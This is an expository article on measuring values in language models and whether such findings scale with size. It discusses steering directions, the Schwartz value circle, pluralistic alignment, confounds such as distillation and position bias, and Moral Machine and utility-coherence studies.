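# Do findings about values in language models hold at larger sizes, and which alignment methods capture plural human values?

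## Values in language models and what it means for a finding to scale

Large language models write text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. People ask them for advice about work, money and family, and the advice tends to favor some values over others, perhaps loyalty over fairness or caution over freedom. Researchers have begun to measure which values a model's answers favor, and to look for those values in its internal computations. Much of this research uses small models that anyone can download. In *BACH-V*, for example, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten values inside six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. If researchers find something like this in a model with 8 billion parameters, what can we infer about a model with 800 billion?

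A finding about one language model does not automatically hold for a larger one. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) describes any single model by its architecture (the layout of its computations, which includes its size), its parameter values at the start of training, and its training data. A result from one model is a result about one such combination. A larger model probably differs in all three, particularly if another company built it, so a different result could have several causes besides size. Trott argues that the field still lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding from one model applies to another.

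### Inside the model

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Suppose a user writes that a friend at work has been claiming expenses she never paid, and asks whether to report her. A base model may continue the text as if it were a forum thread, perhaps with a second poster's similar story, while an instruction-tuned model gives advice.

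As the model processes the message, each of its layers (successive stages of computation) produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Activations change with the text, unlike parameters, which stay fixed from one message to the next. Many researchers use the working hypothesis that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

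To find a direction for benevolence, a researcher can collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one answer in each pair expressing benevolence and the other not. She records the activations for both, averages each set and subtracts:

direction = average activation (benevolent answers) − average activation (other answers)

Two tools use directions like this one. A probe is a simple function that predicts a property from the activations, typically by taking their weighted sum. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction. When the direction is the average difference just described, the method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

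Real activations and directions are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the benevolence direction be (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation at the end of the user's message be (2, 1). A probe that uses this direction as its weights gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering with strength 3 adds (1.8, 2.4), so the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and the probe gives 5. The probe's output is guaranteed to rise whatever the direction stands for, so only an experiment can show whether the advice also changes, say from "report her" to "talk to her first".

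Researchers cannot copy a direction from a small model into a large one. The models' lists of numbers usually differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the seventeenth number in one model has no particular counterpart in the other. Researchers have to find the direction again in each model and then decide what counts as the same finding. Trott lists five kinds of correspondence. For example, two models might have components that do the same job or that sit at a similar relative depth, such as halfway through the layers. They might also share a geometric arrangement, which is the most interesting possibility for values because psychologists already have an arrangement to compare against.

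### Four claims about a model and a value

Saying that a model "has" a value can mean four things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for the others.

A model may be able to describe a value, for example by giving a sensible answer when asked what a loyal person would do in the case of the friend. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge by giving a model four possible actions and asking which best reflects a named value. Zhang and colleagues add a harder test, in which the model must recognize a value in a story that never names it. Both tests measure competence at identifying values, and a model can be equally competent at describing cruelty.

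A model may state a preference for a value by filling in a questionnaire or by saying, for example, that loyalty to friends matters more than an employer's money. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices. Economists distinguish the two because people's choices often don't match the preferences they report.

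A model may represent the value internally. The evidence for this comes from activations and is easy to overinterpret. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. On the lowest rung, a probe may show that activations correlate with loyal advice. This shows that researchers can decode loyalty from the model, but not that the model uses it, because the probe might be responding to the word "friend" in the message. On the next rung, a researcher steers along a direction in the model's activations and checks whether the advice changes. If it does, steering had an effect on the prompts she tried, but the direction may still not be the mechanism behind the model's ordinary advice. The top rung concerns whether a different activation would have produced different advice for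 this particular user. Joshi and colleagues think claims on this rung remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

Finally, a model may act on the value, as when its advice protects the friend though nobody has mentioned loyalty. A chatbot acts only by writing text, but a model with access to email could write to the compliance department itself. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with the advice it gives. For each scenario, the model first marks each of ten values as something to encourage (+1), leave neutral (0) or discourage (−1) when advising the user. In separate tasks, it writes the advice, with and without reasoning beforehand. Both measurements concern the same user with the same problem, so a gap between them can't come from comparing an abstract questionnaire with a concrete dilemma.

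Steered behavior should be recorded separately from unsteered behavior. If adding a benevolence direction makes a model's advice gentler, this shows that the value can be made to influence the output, but not how much it does so when nobody intervenes.

### The Schwartz circle

Most research on values inside models takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle. The table lists them in order around the circle, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top.

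| Group | Value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
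| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break social expectations |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

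The values are ordered by how acting on one affects the others. Someone who pursues personal success often gains authority too, so achievement is next to power. Pursuing success also tends to get in the way of helping others, so benevolence is on the opposite side of the circle. The circle therefore has two broad oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. People still pursue conflicting values, but through different acts and at different times (Schwartz, 2022).

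The boundaries between values are a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) compare the circle to the continuum of colors and divide it into 19 narrower values instead of ten. The finer division helps describe the dilemma about the friend's expenses. Reporting her serves conformity to rules and also universalism, in the sense of justice for everybody. Keeping quiet serves benevolence, in the sense of being a dependable friend. Universalism and benevolence are neighbors on the circle, but they conflict here because universalism concerns everybody and benevolence concerns people close by. Because the circle describes tendencies over many decisions, a single dilemma can't confirm or refute it.

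The circle is a much more demanding test of a model than a list of ten traits. The list requires only ten checks, such as whether steering toward benevolence produces more benevolent answers. A model could pass all ten with directions that have little to do with the values themselves. Suppose the benevolence and power directions both mostly captured emphatic, opinionated writing. Each might still raise the score for its own value, even though the two directions would point nearly the same way and the values oppose each other. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, give this as their reason for looking beyond the steered trait. The theory predicts how similar the values should be in each of the 45 pairs that ten values form, and researchers can compare these predictions numerically with the similarities between a model's directions. It also predicts that steering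 toward benevolence will raise universalism and lower power in the model's answers.

Human values do not fit the circular pattern exactly. Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so values drawn exactly opposite each other are not always the ones most in conflict. With one common questionnaire, benevolence and universalism swapped places in about half the samples, so the same swap in a model would not be a good reason to fault it.

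A good match between the activations and the circle would also tell us how the model represents values, but not which ones it prioritizes. The circle describes how values relate to each other, and Schwartz claims that people with very different priorities share it, so a ruthless executive and a nurse can have the same one. A model trained on human writing could learn which values go together without giving any of them much weight in its advice.

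### Three meanings of pluralism

People have different priorities, so a developer who wants a model to reflect human values has to decide how to handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three definitions that later work uses.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, let W(x) be the set of reasonable answers, which are those supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence or by a substantial part of the public. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response covers W(x). Asked about the friend's expenses, it might present the case for reporting her, for speaking to her first and for staying out of it. Somebody has to decide which answers belong in W(x), and a poor choice produces false balance.

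Under steerable pluralism, a model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a specified perspective. For example, a user might ask for advice from the perspective of someone who puts fairness to coworkers first. Steering in this sense need not involve changing the model's activations; a written instruction may be enough. Developers must choose which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues see a risk of stereotyping when the perspective is broad.

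Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half of a country's employees would report the friend, 30 percent would speak to her and 20 percent would do nothing, the model's answers over many runs should split the same way. This approach suits simulated surveys better than personal advice. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless someone filters them out.

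Meeting one definition of pluralism doesn't guarantee meeting another. A model that lists all three options every time covers the range but doesn't show what share of people choose each. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose judgments define success. In their example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups correctly predicts 50 percent overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Averaging causes a related problem in training. Developers commonly use a reward model, which predicts human comparisons and scores responses, and Sorensen and colleagues object that such methods treat variation between people as noise.

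### Replication and scaling

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting them from new data gathered to answer the same question. Generalizability is the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. These terms fit language models a little awkwardly, because the model is the thing under study. Replicating a finding about models means running the same test on another model, which is partly a test of generalizability in the Academies' sense. Testing whether the finding scales means running that test on a series of model sizes.

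If one team finds a benevolence direction in an 8-billion-parameter model and a second team finds one in another company's model of the same size, the finding looks less like an accident of one company's data or one random starting point. The replication doesn't show whether the finding holds at other sizes. To test that, a scaling study might measure the effect in models from a single family with 1, 4, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters and check whether it grows, holds steady or fades. Two sizes would be too few, because models of equal size can also differ from one another, so a single difference could be ordinary variation rather than a trend. Even the full series covers only one family, and a model with 800 billion parameters is more than eleven times the size of the largest model in it. Extending the trend that far may be reasonable, but it is a forecast that still needs a test.

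Each of the four claims needs its own series of measurements across model sizes, because a model's ability to describe benevolence could level off at a modest size while its behavior kept changing. Limited access makes this harder. Outside researchers can question a company's closed model, as Huang and colleagues did with several, but probing and steering require the activations, which outsiders can generally obtain only from models whose parameters are public. The evidence about small models therefore often concerns representation, while the evidence about the largest ones mostly concerns statements and behavior. A probe result at 8 billion parameters and a questionnaire result at 800 billion measure different things, so they can't be treated as two points on one curve, even if they seem to agree.

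## Setting up a fair comparison between model sizes

A scaling study can attribute differences between models to size only if little else changes with size. Published models of different sizes also differ in many other ways, so most of the work of a fair comparison comes before looking for trends.

### The claim and its measure

The researcher first writes down what she expects to change with size and how she will measure it. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models choose more like the average person in one kind of dilemma. This is narrower than the claim that larger models have better values, which is too vague to test.

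The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as the characters' ages, how many there are and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, the analysis estimates how far the choice shifts when that factor changes and the others stay the same. If a model spares the young 75 percent of the time and the old 25 percent, the effect of age is 0.5. The measure is the distance between the model's nine effects (m) and the human ones (h):

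D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

The effect of model size can depend on what a study measures. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' explanations of moral dilemmas by Kohlberg's stages, a psychological scale of the maturity of moral reasoning. The top two stages dominated at every size, and size accounted for only about 5 percent of the variance. In Takemoto's data, size accounts for half of the variance. The two results are compatible, since a small model can write a principled explanation and still choose differently from most people.

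### Sizes within one family

A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes under one name. Comparing models within a family removes the differences between companies, but mixing generations brings similar differences back. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. The developers had doubled the amount of training text, among other changes. On a chart that mixes the two generations, models of equal size would score quite differently, and if most of the large models were from the newer generation, gains from better data would look like an effect of size.

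Moral judgments also shift between model generations, and not always toward the human average. An earlier paper, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), tested 52 models on the same dilemmas. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was at a distance of 0.8 from the human average, while Llama 3.1 at the same size was at 1.6. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma went from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0 over successive releases.

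Some researchers plot results against a capability score instead of size, partly because companies rarely publish parameter counts for closed models. With a model such as GPT-5.4, outsiders can rank the versions by size but can't say how far apart they are. But a capability score would put an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 next to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so a trend against that score may reflect better data as much as more parameters. A trend that is clear against benchmark scores but not against parameter count within a family is a sign of this confound.

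A model's size can be ambiguous. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 22 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher has to decide in advance which number to use as the model's size.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, a model learns from the word that actually came next in a text. In Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), the student instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token x, by minimizing

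−Σ P_teacher(x) log P_student(x)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people also use the word more loosely, for any training of a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs.

Distillation makes several popular model families poorly suited to size comparisons, because their models differ in training as well as size. Google distilled the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters but trained the 27-billion one from scratch, and it trained the three on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, respectively. In *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by cutting down an 8-billion one, then trained them on the predictions of models with 8 and 70 billion. Qwen's developers put their two flagship Qwen3 models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, through four stages of post-training and distilled the smaller models from them.

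Values can pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the training material is unrelated to values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to side with one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans, on survey questions. These teachers then answered 5,000 questions from a math, general-knowledge or commonsense dataset, and students with 1 to 3 billion parameters trained on the answers. In every combination tested, students of opposing teachers differed on the survey questions in the same direction as their teachers.

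A small model distilled from a larger one may share the larger model's values, which would shrink the measured differences between sizes. If a developer distills only its smaller models, the results may instead jump at the size where distillation stops. In the 2024 Moral Machine study, the two smaller Gemma 2 models were both at a distance of about 2.0 from human judgments, and the largest was at 1.1. Google distilled the two smaller models but trained the largest from scratch, so the improvement could come from either size or training method.

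Distillation does not measurably affect every property of a model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared the distilled Llama 3.2 1B with TinyLlama, a model of nearly the same size and design that was trained without a teacher. A probe for true statements scored 0.831 in both. The effect of distillation therefore has to be checked for each measure. For values, this result is less reassuring than the evidence about survey opinions is worrying.

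### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Training after the base stage can change a model's values a lot without changing its size. Liu and colleagues trained eleven copies of one 8-billion-parameter base model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 means siding only with Republicans and 1 means siding only with Democrats. If a developer trains its small and large models differently after the base stage, a trend across the instruction-tuned versions may have little to do with size.

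Base models avoid this problem but often give unreliable answers to conversational prompts, which is why Takemoto preferred instruction-tuned ones. It is sensible to use two separate series, with base models for work on activations, including how value directions scale, and instruction-tuned models for questions about choices. Qwen3 is a better candidate for the base series than Gemma 2 because all its sizes went through the same stages of base training, and distillation came only afterward.

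### Prompts and position bias

The researcher then uses the same questions, wording and sampling settings for every model size. Identical prompts may still not test the models equally, because models respond partly to where an option appears in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by moving the correct answer to knowledge questions from A to D. With five solved examples in the prompt, the smallest Qwen3 model they tested scored 56.9 points lower when the correct answer was B than when it was A. The table shows the gap in score between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for Qwen3 models without solved examples.

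| Parameters (billions) | Later training | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Distilled | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| 8 | Distilled | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 30 (mixture of experts) | Distilled | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 32 | Four stages | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| 235 (mixture of experts) | Four stages | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Li and colleagues describe the bias as pronounced below 32 billion parameters. The warning is reasonable, but 32 billion is a poor threshold. Most of the fall in bias comes between 1.7 and 8 billion, and the largest model does worse than the 8-billion one when it answers directly. The 32-billion line is also where Qwen stopped distilling. The threshold also fails in Arabic, where the 32-billion model had a gap of 29.5 points even when reasoning step by step.

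For studies of preferences, the danger is that a falling position bias can pass for growing coherence. Suppose a small and a large model have the same preference, so that whenever they respond to content they choose option X over option Y 90 percent of the time. In 60 percent of trials, however, the small model simply takes whichever option comes first, and the large model does so in 10 percent. Researchers usually show each pair in both orders and average the results:

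small model: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

large model: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The large model seems to have a firmer preference. Choices near 50 percent also contradict each other more often by chance, so the small model will look less coherent too. These rates aren't extreme. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between pairs of texts, position decided from 8 to 84 percent of the items in a run, with a median of 40 percent.

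*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that order effects shrink as models grow. It offers a more generous interpretation of these effects, which is that a model forced to choose between options it values equally always picks the same position. If so, averaging over both orders correctly records a tie. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lends this some support, since it found that position mattered most when the two options were close in value.

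But indifference can't be the whole explanation. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 value dilemmas. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials under each ordering, so averaging the two orderings made it look perfectly neutral. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored the same letter under both orderings on all 18 dilemmas. An indifferent model would do so on about a third of them by chance. When the team let DeepSeek-V4-Flash reason, through a less restricted connection, the share dropped to 22 percent and clear preferences appeared. Won and colleagues treat those preferences only as evidence that the earlier 50–50 readings were invalid, not as the model's true values. As a simple remedy, they propose reporting, for each model, the share of questions on which it gives the same letter in both orders. If that share falls with size while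 coherence rises, the coherence result needs to be rechecked.

### Noise

Before interpreting a trend across model sizes, a researcher needs to know how much results vary when size stays the same. The least demanding check is to repeat identical questions. When *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 comparisons, 98.6 percent gave the same winner, but reversing the order of the options changed the winner in almost 9 percent of pairs. Sampling also adds error. With 40 answers to a question, a measured share of 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

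Prompt format matters as well, and more for some models than others. *Gemma 2* reports results from 12 combinations of format and scoring on a knowledge benchmark. The standard deviation was 2.1 points for the smallest Gemma 2 model and about 1 for the two larger ones, but 6.9 for Mistral 7B, a model from another company. Variation from training itself is the hardest to estimate. Liu and colleagues could repeat their training with two more random seeds, but outsiders studying released models can't, so they have to use the spread among models of similar size as a rough substitute.

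### Reading the Moral Machine result

The 2024 study found that distance tended to fall as size increased among open models (rank correlation −0.54). Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, lower than most small models. There were exceptions within families. For example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a smaller distance (1.2) than the 3-billion one (1.5). This reversal is weak evidence against an effect of size, because Meta made both models by cutting down and distilling larger ones.

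Takemoto's 2026 study extended the test to 75 configurations with 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters and fitted a power law, D = c × S^(−0.10), where S is size and c a constant. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −0.10. Multiplying size by k multiplies the distance by k^(−0.10):

- Doubling the size gives 2^(−0.10) ≈ 0.93, a cut of about 7 percent.
- A tenfold increase gives 0.79, a cut of 21 percent.
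- Halving the distance requires k^(−0.10) = 0.5, so k = 2^10, or about a thousandfold increase.

The last figure is sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.01. The required increase would be 550-fold if the exponent were 0.11 and 2,200-fold if it were 0.09.

The fit doesn't establish that the relationship is a power law. R-squared, the share of variance that a curve accounts for, was 0.50 for the power law and 0.47 for a logarithmic curve. These values aren't strictly comparable, because one describes log D and the other D. Even a high R-squared can mislead, as in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), where a power law reached 0.965 on one dataset but lost to a simpler curve on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the errors form a pattern and whether the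 curve predicts larger models left out of the fit. Takemoto's curve also has no floor, so it implies that the distance would eventually approach zero, which nobody has shown.

An R-squared of 0.50 leaves half the variance in log distance unexplained. With 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios per model, little of that can be sampling noise, so most of it probably reflects real differences between models. In Takemoto's regression on size, adjusted for family, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.095 in log₁₀ D. A typical model is therefore about 24 percent above or 20 percent below its predicted distance, a gap equivalent to the effect of a tenfold change in size. If the residuals are roughly normal and independent, a model ten times larger than another will be closer to the human average about 76 percent of the time, and a model twice as large only 59 percent of the time. Size is therefore a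 useful predictor over a wide range, but a poor guide to choosing between two particular models. For example, the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 doubled the distance of the 8-billion-parameter model, and under the power law, reversing that would take about a thousandfold increase in size.

The scatter also makes a single model family a weak test. If a researcher used only the six dense Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, her estimate of the exponent would have a standard error of about 0.07, too large to distinguish 0.10 from zero. She would need to fit a separate line to each of several families and then combine the fits.

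Takemoto handled family in roughly this way, using a mixed-effects regression that gives each family its own level and slope around a common average. The exponent was 0.12, so differences between families don't account for the trend. But there were only five groups, and one of them, "Other", combines GPT, Claude and Mistral. The estimated correlation between family levels and slopes was exactly −1.00, which usually means there is too little data to estimate both. The sizes of the closed models are also estimates, and no variable records which models are distilled.

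The regression included reasoning as a yes-or-no variable and let its effect vary with model size, measured in billions of parameters. The coefficients imply that extended reasoning brings a model about 30 percent closer to human judgments at 1 billion parameters, 20 percent at 10 billion and 9 percent at 100 billion, with no benefit left by about 550 billion. Turning on reasoning helps a small model more than a tenfold increase in size does. Comparing small models without reasoning to large models with it would therefore overstate the effect of size.

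### Closeness to the average person

A model that chose by coin flip would have nine effects of zero, which would put its distance D at about 1.1 or 1.2, based on the human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto quote. Several small models were further from human preferences than that, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The 1-billion-parameter version, at 1.2, may have been closer than the 3-billion one because it chose more randomly rather than more like people. Some of the improvement with size among small models may therefore come from losing strong preferences that people don't share.

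An average can also hide opposed groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example. If age has an effect of 0.8 in one country and 0 in another of equal weight, a model at 0.4 matches the average but neither country. The measure is pluralist in one way, since it penalizes a model for always siding with the majority. People's preference for sparing humans over pets has an effect of about 0.6, which could mean that 80 percent of them always spare the humans and 20 percent always spare the pets. GPT-4 was above 0.9, which is farther from 0.6 than a model would be if it sometimes sided with the minority. But a model can reach 0.6 just by answering inconsistently, even if it has learned nothing about who disagrees or why.

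The Moral Machine distance is closer to a test of distributional pluralism than of the other two kinds, but it uses only nine averages. Both studies acknowledge that a global average hides cultural differences, and Takemoto adds that the participants were mostly from Western countries and that the trend might differ against regional benchmarks. A researcher could study plural values by computing D separately for each country and checking whether larger models get closer to every country's preferences or mainly to those of the countries that dominate the average.

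## Measuring whether a model's stated preferences are coherent

The Moral Machine distance compares a model's choices with people's, while coherence is how well the model's choices fit with each other. A model can be coherent even if most people would reject its preferences. Coherence matters because researchers can ask about only a few of the choices a model might face. If the model's choices fit together, the ones researchers have seen help them predict the rest.

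### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including the gift of a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike and Japanese citizenship for some AIs. Each prompt showed the model two outcomes, labeled A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. The study presented each selected pair to the model 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

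Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. For N outcomes the team used 2N log₂ N pairs by default, or about 9,000 here. They started with random pairs, fitted a first set of scores, and then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and few comparisons so far.

The scores come from a Thurstonian utility model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². On each occasion the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities are independent and normally distributed, the probability of choosing x over y is

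P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below k. Suppose x has mean 1, y has mean 0, and both have variance 0.25. The denominator is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, the ratio is 1.41, and Φ(1.41) is about 0.92. The utility model therefore predicts that x will win about 18 trials out of 20.

Testing coherence takes at least three outcomes, because some choice of means will reproduce any percentage for a single pair. If a third outcome, z, has mean −1 and the same variance, y should beat z 92 percent of the time and x should beat z 99.8 percent of the time. If the language model picks y over z at that rate but usually picks z over x, no three means can fit all its choices. Only differences between means matter, so a negative utility doesn't show that a model dislikes an outcome.

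### Trends with capability

The conference version of *Utility Engineering* tested the scores on pairs left out of the fit. The scores predicted the favored outcome for 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's held-out pairs but only 50.3 percent of those from a simulated chooser that answered at random, so the method doesn't find preferences in pure noise. GPT-4o was also decisive, choosing the favored outcome in 90.3 percent of its answers on average. The random chooser reached 58.7 percent because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

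Several measures of coherence improved with capability:

- **Fit.** Held-out accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge questions (correlation 0.76).
- **Cycles.** A cycle is a set of three choices that go in a circle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Coin flips would produce one in a quarter of all triples, and the rate fell below 1 percent in the largest models. GPT-4o's reported log probability of −1.61 would be about 2.5 percent in base 10, so the lower figure doesn't apply to every leading model.
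- **Lotteries.** The utility of a 50 percent chance of $100 should equal the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. The error shrank as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.87).

The team describes these as effects of scale, but the models also span several generations, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3 and from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5. Better training data and weaker position bias could each explain part of the trend.

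The team also looked for utilities inside the models. They ran each outcome through a model and trained linear probes on the activations to predict the outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance. The best layer's probe predicted choices at close to chance in Llama 3.2 1B and did better in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In larger models, the probes came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. Like other probe results, this doesn't show that the models use the utilities when choosing.

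The result is less clear as a scaling trend because it compares three models from three releases, and the smallest is distilled. A small model's choices are also harder to predict from any set of scores. If its fitted utilities are mostly noise, there is little for a probe to detect, even if the model represents outcomes well. It would help to report each probe's accuracy as a share of the fitted utilities' accuracy for the same model.

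### The ladder test

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit shows much. They cite philosophers who argue that it is easy to represent choices with a utility function, and that what matters is whether the preferences extend to new cases. This gives too little credit to the held-out test, which random answers failed. But the held-out pairs involved the same 500 outcomes as the fitted pairs, so a high score shows that a model's preferences extend to new pairings of the same outcomes, which is less than Ajayi and colleagues ask for.

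Their own test assumes that a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property. In the ladder for a statement about a recession, the bottom step would be the deepest recession and the top step the mildest. GPT-5.5 ran three checks on 146 such ladders, and 100 remained. The check that each step changed only the intended property was lenient. Only 9 ladders clearly passed it, but the 115 with inconclusive results were not excluded.

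The model then compared each of the seven steps with the same 30 statements, 20 times each, with the order reversed in half the trials. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls. For example, win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass, but the curve would fail if the fifth rate were 0.48.

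The table shows 11 of the 16 configurations. The trend column gives the share of curves in which wins became significantly more frequent at higher steps. The last column comes from a separate task in which the model directly compared steps of the same ladder.

| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall (%) | Curves with an upward trend (%) | Ladders in perfect order (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
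| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3 | 86.1 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1 | 82.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | Off | 41.3 | 77.2 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2 | 76.8 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3 | 70.0 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | On | 58.6 | 66.3 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 76.0 | 63.5 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.1 | 58.0 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 60.0 | 81.5 | 34 |
| Ministral 3B | Off | 58.2 | 83.6 | 12 |
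| GLM-4.5 base model | Off | 10.1 | 87.4 | Not tested |

Across all 16 configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of curves never fell. Within GPT-5.4, Mini, the middle size, did best with or without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning beat Standard without it. Ministral 3B did about as well as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge from scale and that reasoning matters more. They acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate, and suggest that distillation itself may make a model more coherent. That would explain why Mini did so well, but they didn't test it.

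They also found the lowest monotonicity on personal freedom and religion, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This would matter for plural values if it held up, but after filtering, only three ladders concerned personal freedom and only one concerned religion.

### Flat curves and small dips

A flat curve also passes the main test, because it never falls. Suppose a ladder describes better and better apartments, and the comparison statement is that a child recovers from a terminal illness. If a model picks the child's recovery every time, the apartments have a win rate of zero at all seven steps. These choices are sensible, but they don't show whether the model distinguishes better apartments from worse ones. A model that based its choices only on the comparison statements could pass on all 3,000 curves.

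Flat curves fail the trend test, which ranks the models very differently from the main test, monotonicity. Across the 16 configurations, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.58. Nano without reasoning is second from the bottom on monotonicity but third from the top on trend. Opus 4.6 with reasoning is first on monotonicity and last on trend. Of Opus's curves, 80.1 percent never fell but only 58.0 percent had a significant trend, so at least 22 percent passed the monotonicity test without a significant trend. Similarly, at least 61 percent of Nano's curves had a significant upward trend but dipped at some point.

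Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus's average curves as "notably flat". Opus can still tell the steps apart, since it chose the better one in at least 98 percent of direct comparisons. These findings are compatible, just as someone can prefer a good apartment to a bad one and still rank both below a child's life.

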